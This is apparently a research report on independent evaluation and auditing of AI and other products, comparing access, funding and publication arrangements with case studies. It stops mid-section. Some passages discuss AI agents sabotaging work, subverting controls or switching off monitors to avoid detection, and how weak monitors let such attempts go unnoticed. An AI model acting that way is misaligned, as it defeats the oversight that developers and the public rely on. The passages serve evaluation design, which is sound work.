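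In autumn 2026 METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because a developer whose AI does most of the work of building better AI could advance faster than anyone can test the results. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times.

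Readers can't check this estimate. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. METR had negotiated the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It was also free to share its main conclusions about risk. The public therefore knows roughly how much evidence was withheld but has to rely on METR's judgement of what it shows.

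METR has at least shown that it will disagree with a company it is reviewing. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models had been low as of 15 July. But METR thought it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold by that date.

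### What "employee-like access" has meant so far

Evaluators and researchers soon tried to make the developers' promise more specific. On 18 September 2026, more than 100 of them signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. The signatories include the Nobel laureate in physics Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, and staff of organisations that hope to embed evaluators with the developers.

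The letter sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent and keep editorial control. No frontier developer should own or govern them, give them other significant business, or pay them according to their findings.
2. Developers should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and to speak directly to the company's board. Redactions should be limited in time and should protect only critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
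4. Evaluators should be safe from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding, when they report something unflattering.
5. Access should match that of the senior employees who carry out comparable assessments, including private conversations with staff.

The letter gives AEF-1, a standard from the same Forum that sets minimum terms for outside evaluations, as an early example of such conditions. AVERI staff helped write AEF-1, and Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard". GovAI's paper *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published three days after the letter, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. These assessments would start with the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions on those agents, and the alignment of the models.

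OpenAI soon followed with its own version, announcing pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR may set its own priorities within that run, according to an OpenAI description quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

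In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the non-profit research laboratory Transluce published unusually detailed terms for its work with OpenAI. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has kept internal, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also review selected alignment tests and many transcripts. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access, and may ask for redactions. It covers computing costs but pays no fee. Transluce may report which requests OpenAI refused, and it can take disputes to an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

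Transluce itself says that this is not comparable to employee-level access. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She argued that employees tell evaluators what they have missed, and that documents selected by the company cannot easily replace this. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

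The pilots clearly fail the letter's fifth condition. They do better on transparency about terms, since Transluce and Apollo can both explain how the limits affected their conclusions. Apollo may publish something it learned in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but if OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. The most damaging restriction is probably the ban on Transluce publishing any results on internal-only models, because the use of models inside the company was one of the main arguments for embedding evaluators.

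Goodfire may not meet the first condition. It will analyse the inner workings of OpenAI's models with its own commercial software, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire rejected the idea. The work may well make the models safer, but Goodfire's published findings deserve less weight as independent evidence than METR's.

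### California's designated auditors

These arrangements are contracts between a developer and an evaluator, so either can withdraw, and anyone can call themselves an evaluator. California has begun to address the second problem with SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law provides for independent verification organizations (IVOs), AI auditors that the state has designated as expert in assessing AI risks. An IVO can be a person, a partnership, an academic institution, a non-profit or a corporation.

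The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the designation criteria, so developers may release several generations of models before the first designation. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess risks and choose suitable metrics, employs enough experts, manages conflicts of interest and is free from control by the company it assesses. An IVO may charge that company reasonable market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result. The agency must also decide when to suspend or end a designation, based on factors such as misleading audit reports, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will help to identify standards.

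No company has to hire an IVO. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, the fact that an audit followed one of the identified standards is relevant but not conclusive. A court could still hold a chatbot's maker liable for dangerous medical advice after an IVO audit. The possible legal benefit gives developers some reason to pay for an audit, but a weak one, because they cannot know in advance how much it will help.

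Earlier versions of the law were more ambitious. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) includes the enacted text and a summary that fits an earlier version, in which a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission would have overseen the development and use of AI, designated IVOs to assess plans for reducing risk, set fees and adopted regulations. Legislators dropped the commission and gave a smaller task to an existing agency. The bill that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 would also have given companies with certified models a defence in lawsuits over injuries. McNerney's office describes the law as a voluntary, flexible framework in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

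Dropping the legal defence was sensible while nobody knows how good the audits will be, because a developer could have paid for an audit that missed a fault and then used it as a defence against people the fault injured. But the enacted law gives auditors no right to see anything and does not require them to publish their audits. Each IVO must report yearly on its methods and on changes in its governance and funding. If it redacts the report, it must describe and justify what it removed and keep the full version for five years.

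A companion measure, AB 1405, provides for a registry of AI auditors. A registry helps clients find auditors, while designation as an IVO is meant to show that an auditor is competent. Clients could easily confuse the two, much as they confuse accreditation with notification in the EU.

### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on a promise from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House accord on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. The company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities, poor alignment and unintended hacking. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and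 an independent external auditor or evaluator checks again. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

This resembles how large companies check their financial accounts. It improves on a single test before release because somebody inside the company has to act on what the auditor finds. However, the accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Microsoft and Amazon are not among its six signatories.

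*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies accepted in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form its internal team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold the first board meeting on compliance. No deadline applies to the auditors' work itself.

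The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for settling the standards, which is awkward because auditors need criteria fixed beforehand. Developers will also write the standards themselves, so a developer could set an easy one and pass, as the triage vendor in the earlier example did when it aimed to find 90% of urgent patients. A good auditor would say that the standard was too low, but only if the contract allowed such comments.

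OpenAI presents its November pilots as part of keeping its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but argues that the pilots do not meet the earlier promise of employee-level access. The four pilots concentrate on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. The accord's controls also cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, so another auditor would still have much to check.

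Congress could make such promises legally binding. A draft bill called the Great American AI Act has a part on verification.

### External evaluators under the EU code

The EU wrote terms for outside evaluators more than a year before the accord, in the safety and security chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. A developer that signs the chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test any model that poses a systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. The evaluators need significant expertise in the risk concerned, experience in testing models, and information security suited to what they will see. The developer must give them adequate access, information, time and resources. It may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission, which stops it from using one test to prepare its model for the next.

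A developer does not need an outside evaluator if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the developer has searched early and properly without finding a qualified candidate. The code gives a public call open for 20 working days as an example of a proper search. With so few specialists, the second exception could apply often. It would be harder to abuse if the EU published a list of qualified evaluators, as it does with notified bodies.

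There will also be arguments over what counts as "adequate" access. One developer might let evaluators run ordinary queries, while another might give them a version without safeguards or access to the model's internals, and each could call this adequate for the risk in question. The developer sends any available evaluators' reports to the Commission's AI Office with its own report on the model. The public gets only a summary, and only where it is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

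OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act requires companies to evaluate models with systemic risk whether or not they sign, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it evaluates its models properly. This is the only arrangement in the table backed by a regulator that can impose fines.

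| | Who qualifies | Access | Publication | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Evaluator Forum's letter | Evaluators that no frontier developer owns, governs or pays by result | Equal to that of senior staff who do comparable work | Findings and evidence, after limited redaction | No |
| OpenAI's pilot with Transluce | Transluce staff whom OpenAI approves | Six weeks with selected models, tests and records | A report after redaction, with nothing on internal-only models | No |
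| California's SB 813 | Auditors the state designates, under criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Left to the contract | A yearly report on the auditor's methods and funding | No |
| White House accord | An "independent" external auditor or evaluator | Left to the contract | Reports to a committee of the board | No |
| EU code of practice | Independent evaluators with expertise in the risk, testing experience and good security | "Adequate" access, information, time and resources | Reports to the AI Office, public summaries where needed | Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duty to evaluate is not |

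### Access and evidence

Most of these negotiations are about what evaluators may see. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) instead addresses how to ensure the results are useful. Even an evaluator with the same access as staff and a million documents may be unable to say whether a model is safe.

If an evaluator reads 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts of a company's internal agents and finds no sabotage, the upper bound on the rate of sabotage is about 0.1% by the rule of three. For a company whose agents complete ten million sessions a month, that could still mean up to 10,000 cases of sabotage a month. If the company chose the transcripts, the bound does not hold. The evaluator's right to draw the sample may therefore matter more than permission to read more files.

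The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Reading a model's reasoning helps evaluators only if the reasoning reflects what the model goes on to do.

Apollo Research has campaigned for more access, but its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. It proposes that the developer state its safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or refute each one, then report publicly. In its pilot at OpenAI, Apollo will examine four such claims: that training did not reward models for subverting controls, that strong tests do not elicit such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal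 use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Claims make it clearer what evidence would count against the developer. One log of an agent switching off a monitor to avoid discovery would refute the third claim, but only someone with access to the logs could find it. Confirming that claim is much harder, because it depends on the fourth. If agents have made two attempts, the chance that both went unnoticed is 4% (0.2 × 0.2) when monitors catch 80% of attempts, but 64% (0.8 × 0.8) when they catch only 20%, which would make a clean record very weak evidence. The chance is higher still if both attempts used the same trick. An evaluator therefore has to test the monitors before relying on a lack of detections, as METR's researcher was doing at Anthropic.

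The objection is valid against treating access as an end in itself, but it is not a reason to give evaluators less access. An evaluator with a well-chosen claim to test and a sound method still can't use them without the logs. Access helps evaluators find faults more than it helps them certify that there are none, and developers would be wrong to advertise a pilot as proof of safety.

Apollo's condition that findings must carry weight is the furthest from being met. A notified body in the EU can keep a product off the market by withholding a certificate, but OpenAI's outside evaluators cannot stop a release. They can report their findings to the company and, within the limits on publication, to the public. Transluce can also report to the board's committee.

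## Objections to paid third-party evaluation

Some critics think evaluators at OpenAI and elsewhere already intrude too far, even though those at OpenAI cannot stop a release. Several trade associations argue that outside evaluation should wait for agreed standards, and some developers have long preferred to assess their own systems. Other critics, mostly researchers and civil-rights advocates, think a developer-funded audit can leave the public worse informed than no audit.

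### The case for self-assessment

The engineers who built the triage tool know which hospitals supplied the notes, which fixes failed and where earlier versions went wrong. A laboratory would need weeks to learn this. The engineers can also test every new version, while a laboratory usually sees one. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, notes that self-assessments will often be the starting point for independent ones. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of frontier developers, treats outside assessment as a complement to its members' internal teams.

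Outside review also delays improvements. Suppose an update raises the tool's recall from 95% to 97%, and the hospitals that use it see 10,000 urgent patients a week. During a three-week review, the old version would miss 600 patients whom the new one would have caught. Small vendors also find reviews harder to afford. If an audit costs £50,000, that is 10% of sales for a start-up that earns £500,000 and 0.01% for a company that earns £500 million. Finally, each outsider given access to the training data or the model's parameters adds to the risk of a leak.

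Another objection is that AI auditing lacks standards. BSA (2024), a trade association for business software companies, praises internal impact assessments and points out that audits in finance and cybersecurity rest on strong standards and oversight. The associations that opposed California's auditing bills made the same point. In a letter against AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", according to a 1 July 2026 analysis of the companion bill, SB 813, for the Assembly's privacy committee. They wanted auditors to have certified expertise, face consequences for misconduct and owe their clients confidentiality.

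TechNet also warned that Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing their own schemes, so a developer might have to follow several incompatible sets of best practices. The Chamber doubted that the proposed seven-member commission could judge standards for fields as different as health care and transport. Legislators later dropped the commission, so the Chamber's objection no longer applies, but TechNet's becomes stronger as more states write their own rules.

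EU legislators had a related reason for letting most providers of high-risk AI systems assess their own systems. According to Recital 125 of the AI Act, professional certifiers' experience was in product safety, while uses such as hiring posed different risks, so legislators limited third-party assessment "at least in an initial phase".

### Do developers know best?

Neither the letter nor the recital supports permanent self-assessment. The trade associations accepted that auditors should be independent, and the EU legislators' reason for allowing self-assessment applies only until certifiers know enough about AI. But certifiers will learn slowly if hardly anyone has to hire them.

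There is good evidence that developers know more about their systems, but this doesn't show that they will tell others what they know. The committee's analysis cites a booking program that American Airlines supplied to other airlines in the 1980s. It listed American's own flights first even when they were longer or more expensive. Questioned in a congressional investigation, the company's president called this preferential display "the competitive raison d'etre" of the system. An internal assessment would have found only what the company already knew, and passengers would still not have known about it.

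Insiders also miss problems, such as the weaknesses CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. By contrast, LNE's test of Median Technologies' cancer program increased confidence in the program but apparently found no new faults.

The fear of leaks is reasonable, though the passages the committee quotes from the letter contain no example of an AI auditor leaking anything. Accountants and notified bodies handle secrets under a duty of confidentiality. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a similar duty for evaluators of frontier models. They could not copy, keep or disclose details such as a model's architecture, but would otherwise be largely free to publish criticism.

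Delaying an update can harm patients, but so can releasing it without review. If the triage update had contained a fault that lowered recall by two points, an unreviewed release would have missed 200 more patients a week until somebody noticed. Whether a review is worth a three-week delay depends on how often it finds such faults, and nobody has good figures for that. Evaluators can also shorten the wait by reviewing significant changes in full and only a sample of minor ones.

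Legislators can deal with cost by exempting small firms. In May 2026 Illinois's legislature passed a bill, SB 315, that would require annual independent audits only of frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. In 2024 Anthropic had argued for developing a testing regime by trial and error before settling its standards, but by June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory testing of the largest models by qualified third parties. Large developers may have mixed motives, since they can easily afford audits that may keep out poorer competitors. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports a warning from the Center for Democracy and Technology about such "regulatory moats".

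The lack of standards is the strongest objection, but the history of financial auditing only partly supports it. Congress began to require audited accounts from companies selling securities to the public in 1933, but American accountants did not adopt a formal set of generally accepted auditing standards, which grew out of those compulsory audits, until the late 1940s. In the meantime, auditors approved the accounts of the drug company McKesson & Robbins without checking its warehouses, and about $19 million of its assets turned out not to exist. If an AI law also required audits before standards existed, similar failures could be expected in its early years. That is more a reason to give early audits little legal weight, as California has done, than a reason to have no audits.

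### Audit washing

Other critics warn of "audit washing", a term modelled on greenwashing for using an inadequate audit to claim credit for safety or fairness that nobody has established. In the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu argue that a bad audit is at best meaningless and at worst excuses the harm it was supposed to reduce. Their abstract for *AI Audit Washing and Accountability* calls it "fanciful at this stage" to expect algorithmic audits to work like established financial audits.

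An audit can mislead even if every statement in it is true. Suppose one hiring tool in five discriminates seriously. A thorough audit passes 95% of the sound tools and 10% of the discriminatory ones, so about 2.6% of the tools that pass are discriminatory. A narrow audit, which leaves out the groups or uses where the discrimination occurs, passes the same share of sound tools but 80% of the discriminatory ones. About 17% of the tools that pass it are discriminatory, only slightly less than the 20% among all tools. An applicant who mistakes the narrow audit for the thorough one underestimates the risk almost sevenfold.

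In January 2021 HireVue, an American company that sells video interview software, announced that an outside auditor had found that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. The auditor had examined only one use, ready-made tests for applicants early in their careers. Readers of the announcement could easily have thought the audit covered everything HireVue sold.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil-liberties group, thinks New York City's law requiring audits of hiring tools is too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues looked for these audits at 391 employers and found them at 18. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool falls under the law, so the researchers could not tell whether the other 373 had broken it.

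Frontier developers also influence what their assessors look at. In September 2026, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the company time to fix problems before the assessor publishes them. Security researchers commonly accept such a delay, and it does little harm if it has a fixed time limit.

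Another objection is that the people a system affects have no say in its evaluation. Patients ranked by a triage tool and job applicants rejected by a hiring tool are not party to the contract between the vendor and the testing laboratory. CDT observes that industry proposals for outside assessment mostly concern catastrophic risks, which may leave out harms to civil rights. The four areas in Amodei's proposal, for example, are cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. AVERI's proposed audits are an exception because they include social effects.

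Miranda Bogen, who directs CDT's AI governance lab and once led responsible-AI strategy at Meta, said in an interview that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). She asked for measurement standards, channels for telling outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix deficiencies, and a clear division of responsibilities. On the day the interview was published, she and two colleagues also published a piece on eight factors that make third-party assessment effective.

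Critics have shown that clients often control the scope of evaluations and that affected people are seldom consulted, but not that certificates reduce criticism. The TRUSTe case comes closest, because dubious websites sought out a lenient seal, but this does not establish whether visitors stopped complaining about them. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a survey of the field that catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations, says more cautiously that unverifiable claims of having been audited may worsen bias and harm.

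Supporters of accredited evaluation can answer that audit washing is common where evaluators aren't accredited. An accredited laboratory works within a published scope, and ISO/IEC 17065 requires an accredited product certifier to act when a client uses its certificate misleadingly. A hiring company that presented a narrow certificate as covering its whole range could lose it, although the rule doesn't widen what the certificate covers.

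Many of the critics want better audits rather than fewer. *Who Audits the Auditors?* recommends compulsory independent audits against clear standards, recommends involving the people most likely to be harmed, and considers accrediting auditors. In *Assessing AI*, Bogen (2025) advises assessors to match scope and independence to the purpose of the assessment. Bogen also advises them to disclose their methods and the version they tested, which an accredited laboratory should already be doing.

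### Testing without the company's consent

Anyone who can buy, query or observe a product can test it without asking its maker. The tester chooses the question, keeps the results and has no obligation to the company. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Outsider Oversight*, based on experience in other fields, that AI policy should make room for third parties of this kind. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, tests AI products that children use and lists 22 assessments in *AI Risk Assessments*.

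The best-known example is Gender Shades, published in 2018 by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries and labelled each by sex and skin type. They then ran the photographs through commercial programs that classify faces as male or female, made by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women, a difference that average accuracy had hidden.

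In a follow-up the next year, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini measured whether naming the companies had changed anything. They ran the same photographs through new versions of the three companies' systems in August 2018, and also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
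| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions within seven months of the audit. The improvement is large, and publicity is the most natural explanation. This is not proven, because nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in the first round, and they may have been improving at the same rate from a worse start. The named companies also knew which photographs to expect, and could have improved more on those than on faces in general. Amazon disputed its result, saying the researchers had tested an outdated version and a different function from the one police used to identify people. Outsiders are vulnerable to this objection because they cannot see how customers configure a product.

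Most outside audits have little effect, but one of Twitter's picture-cropping tool did draw a response. Users noticed in 2020 that the tool seemed to favour white faces, and the company's own tests then confirmed it. The users had raised a question that the company had not answered in public but had the means to settle.

Outsiders also choose the measure, and the choice can decide the verdict. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica used public records from Broward County, Florida, to examine COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had marked 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, against 23% of white defendants. Its maker replied that a given score meant much the same chance of reoffending in both groups. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that both could be right, because the measures are tied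 together:

false-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

Suppose a program that predicts reoffending has 60% precision and 60% recall in each of two groups. If half of one group reoffends, its false-positive rate is 40%. If 40% of the other group reoffends, its false-positive rate is 27%. Unless the program predicts perfectly, no change to it can equalise all three measures while the groups' reoffending rates differ. Supporters of accredited evaluation reasonably argue that someone other than the tester should therefore settle the criterion beforehand. But before ProPublica's article, there was little public pressure on anyone to do so.

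Testing without the developer's consent suits released products and faults that show in their output, but it cannot cover a model that a company uses only internally. It therefore works better as a complement to accredited evaluation than as a replacement.

### Legal protection for outside testers

Companies' terms of use often forbid fake accounts, automated queries or attempts to bypass safeguards, and a tester may need all three. In the United States, the main worry used to be the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime. A federal court in Washington ruled in 2020 that researchers who planned to test hiring websites with fictitious profiles would not commit that crime merely by breaking the sites' terms. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act further in 2021, and in 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research.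 But a test for racial bias may not count as security research, and the policy does not stop companies from suing.

Another law forbids people to bypass digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. In October 2024 the US copyright authorities refused to exempt researchers who study bias and other harmful output of generative models. They reasoned that the researchers' problems came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. Developers can still close testers' accounts, for example.

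Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, say that many researchers keep the flaws they find to themselves, or report them to only one developer even when other companies' models share them. With 32 co-authors, they drafted wording that developers can adopt to protect good-faith testers, and proposed a centre to pass each report to every company concerned. Experts at a workshop described by Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, also called for legal protection. Johnson (2026) reports in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, introduced a voluntary framework for such protection in January 2026.

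A company's promise of safe harbour protects only people who test that company's systems, so a developer that expects bad results can decline to make one. Legislators could extend the protection to everyone, but they have mostly focused on developers' duties. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found that none of ten state bills on frontier AI included a safe harbour, even for the related case of researchers who use AI to look for flaws in other software.

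## Does it matter who chooses and pays the evaluator?

Testers who work without a company's consent have no obligations to it. Most other evaluators are chosen and paid by the company whose product they judge, and that company decides whether to hire them again. Supporters of accredited testing and of assurance markets accept this arrangement and rely on accreditation, professional rules and reputation to keep evaluators honest. People who worry about audit washing expect evaluators to please the company because it can replace them.

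Whether it matters who chooses and pays the evaluator is partly a question of fact, and it underlies most disagreements about how to organise evaluation. No published experiment seems to have tested it on AI evaluators. The closest evidence is a randomised experiment on pollution auditors in India. New York's audits of hiring tools and a European scandal over breast implants also provide some evidence, but neither includes a comparison group.

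### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to undergo a yearly audit. The factory hires and pays a private audit firm. The firm's staff visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and report to the factory and the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how they changed this market for 233 factories, chosen at random, and left it alone for another 240. The reform had four parts:

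1. The researchers drew each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900. Factories in the old system paid about 24,000 on average.
3. Engineers from independent colleges measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

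The old price was below the researchers' estimate of what the measurements cost, which suggests that auditors often did not take them. To check, the researchers also sent engineers to a sample of factories in the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particles in chimney gas, they reported that 93% of factories were within the limit, while the engineers found that only 41% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

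Under the reform, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly one reading in twenty. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported compliance less often at factories under the reform, so the improvement did not come simply from better firms joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, the reformed factories also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The fall was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few very dirty factories in the old system account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

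Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator was far more likely to punish extreme violations severely. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where a factory exceeded the limit by less than half. More honest reports seem to have reduced pollution where factories expected the regulator to act on them.

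The experiment cannot show how much of this came from changing who paid, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment, a higher fee and re-checks together. They had too few factories to test each part separately. They argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor whom nobody checks could pocket a higher fee or share it with the factory, and an auditor who still needs factories to hire it would profit from a reputation for leniency. This reasoning about incentives is plausible, but the researchers did not test it.

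Auditors at the reformed factories reported more pollution even before the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus cannot explain the whole effect. Their reported readings rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations when it began. This suggests the bonus helped, although the comparison is between two years, not between randomly chosen groups.

### Local Law 144 in practice

New York City's law on hiring tools requires an auditor with no financial stake in the employer or the result, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor. Because the city sets the formula for the impact ratio, the auditor has little freedom to pick a flattering measure. The employer has much more freedom because it decides whether the law applies to its tool.

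For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and applicant notices required by New York City's Local Law 144. The students searched in autumn 2023 as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, and found published audits at only 18 employers and 13 of the required notices. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same program and only one of them would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

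Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the usual warning threshold. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below it, and several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with two low ratios before the students began their search. An employer that publishes a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination, and such a case can cost much more than the city's fines, which the researchers put at no more than $547,500 a year.

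Even honest auditors could not correct for employers choosing which results to publish. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half of the tools have a ratio below 0.8. If all 50 employers with good results publish them, but only five of the 50 with bad results do, the public sees 55 audits, 91% of them favourable.

A later study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), covered more audits and found less favorable results. Of the 116 audits it collected from 11 auditors, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two studies' findings differ less than they seem to, because a single audit reports many ratios. But the quality of the audits varied widely. Some used applicant scores from a random-number generator, which can't show how a tool treats real applicants. One auditor awarded passes, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed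 anyone.

Most audits also lacked data on the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, for an impact ratio of 0.9, and another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If all 100 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 90 out of 300, or 30%, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. Under assumptions this extreme, Gerchick and colleagues calculate that 70% of the reported ratios could really be below 0.8. If the applicants with missing data had the same mix of sex and race as the rest, the figure would be 28%.

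Enforcement was weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement up to June 2025. The city's consumer department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The city's hotline also misrouted three-quarters of their test calls. The department had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. It has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

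The law was still in effect in August 2026, when Cunningham and Witt (2026) cited the Comptroller's findings in a legal briefing. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders research on how such tools affect employees. None of the evidence compares auditors chosen by employers with auditors chosen by someone else, so it cannot show that payment biased the audits. But it does show that a client who controls an audit's scope and publication can mislead the public without influencing the auditor.

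### The PIP breast implants

About 300,000 women received silicone breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017). PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification company, as its notified body. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. It also certified the implants' design in 2004, based on a file that named an approved gel made by NuSil. In March 2010, French health inspectors found that PIP had filled many of the implants with a different gel. Criminal investigators traced the substitution to October 2002.

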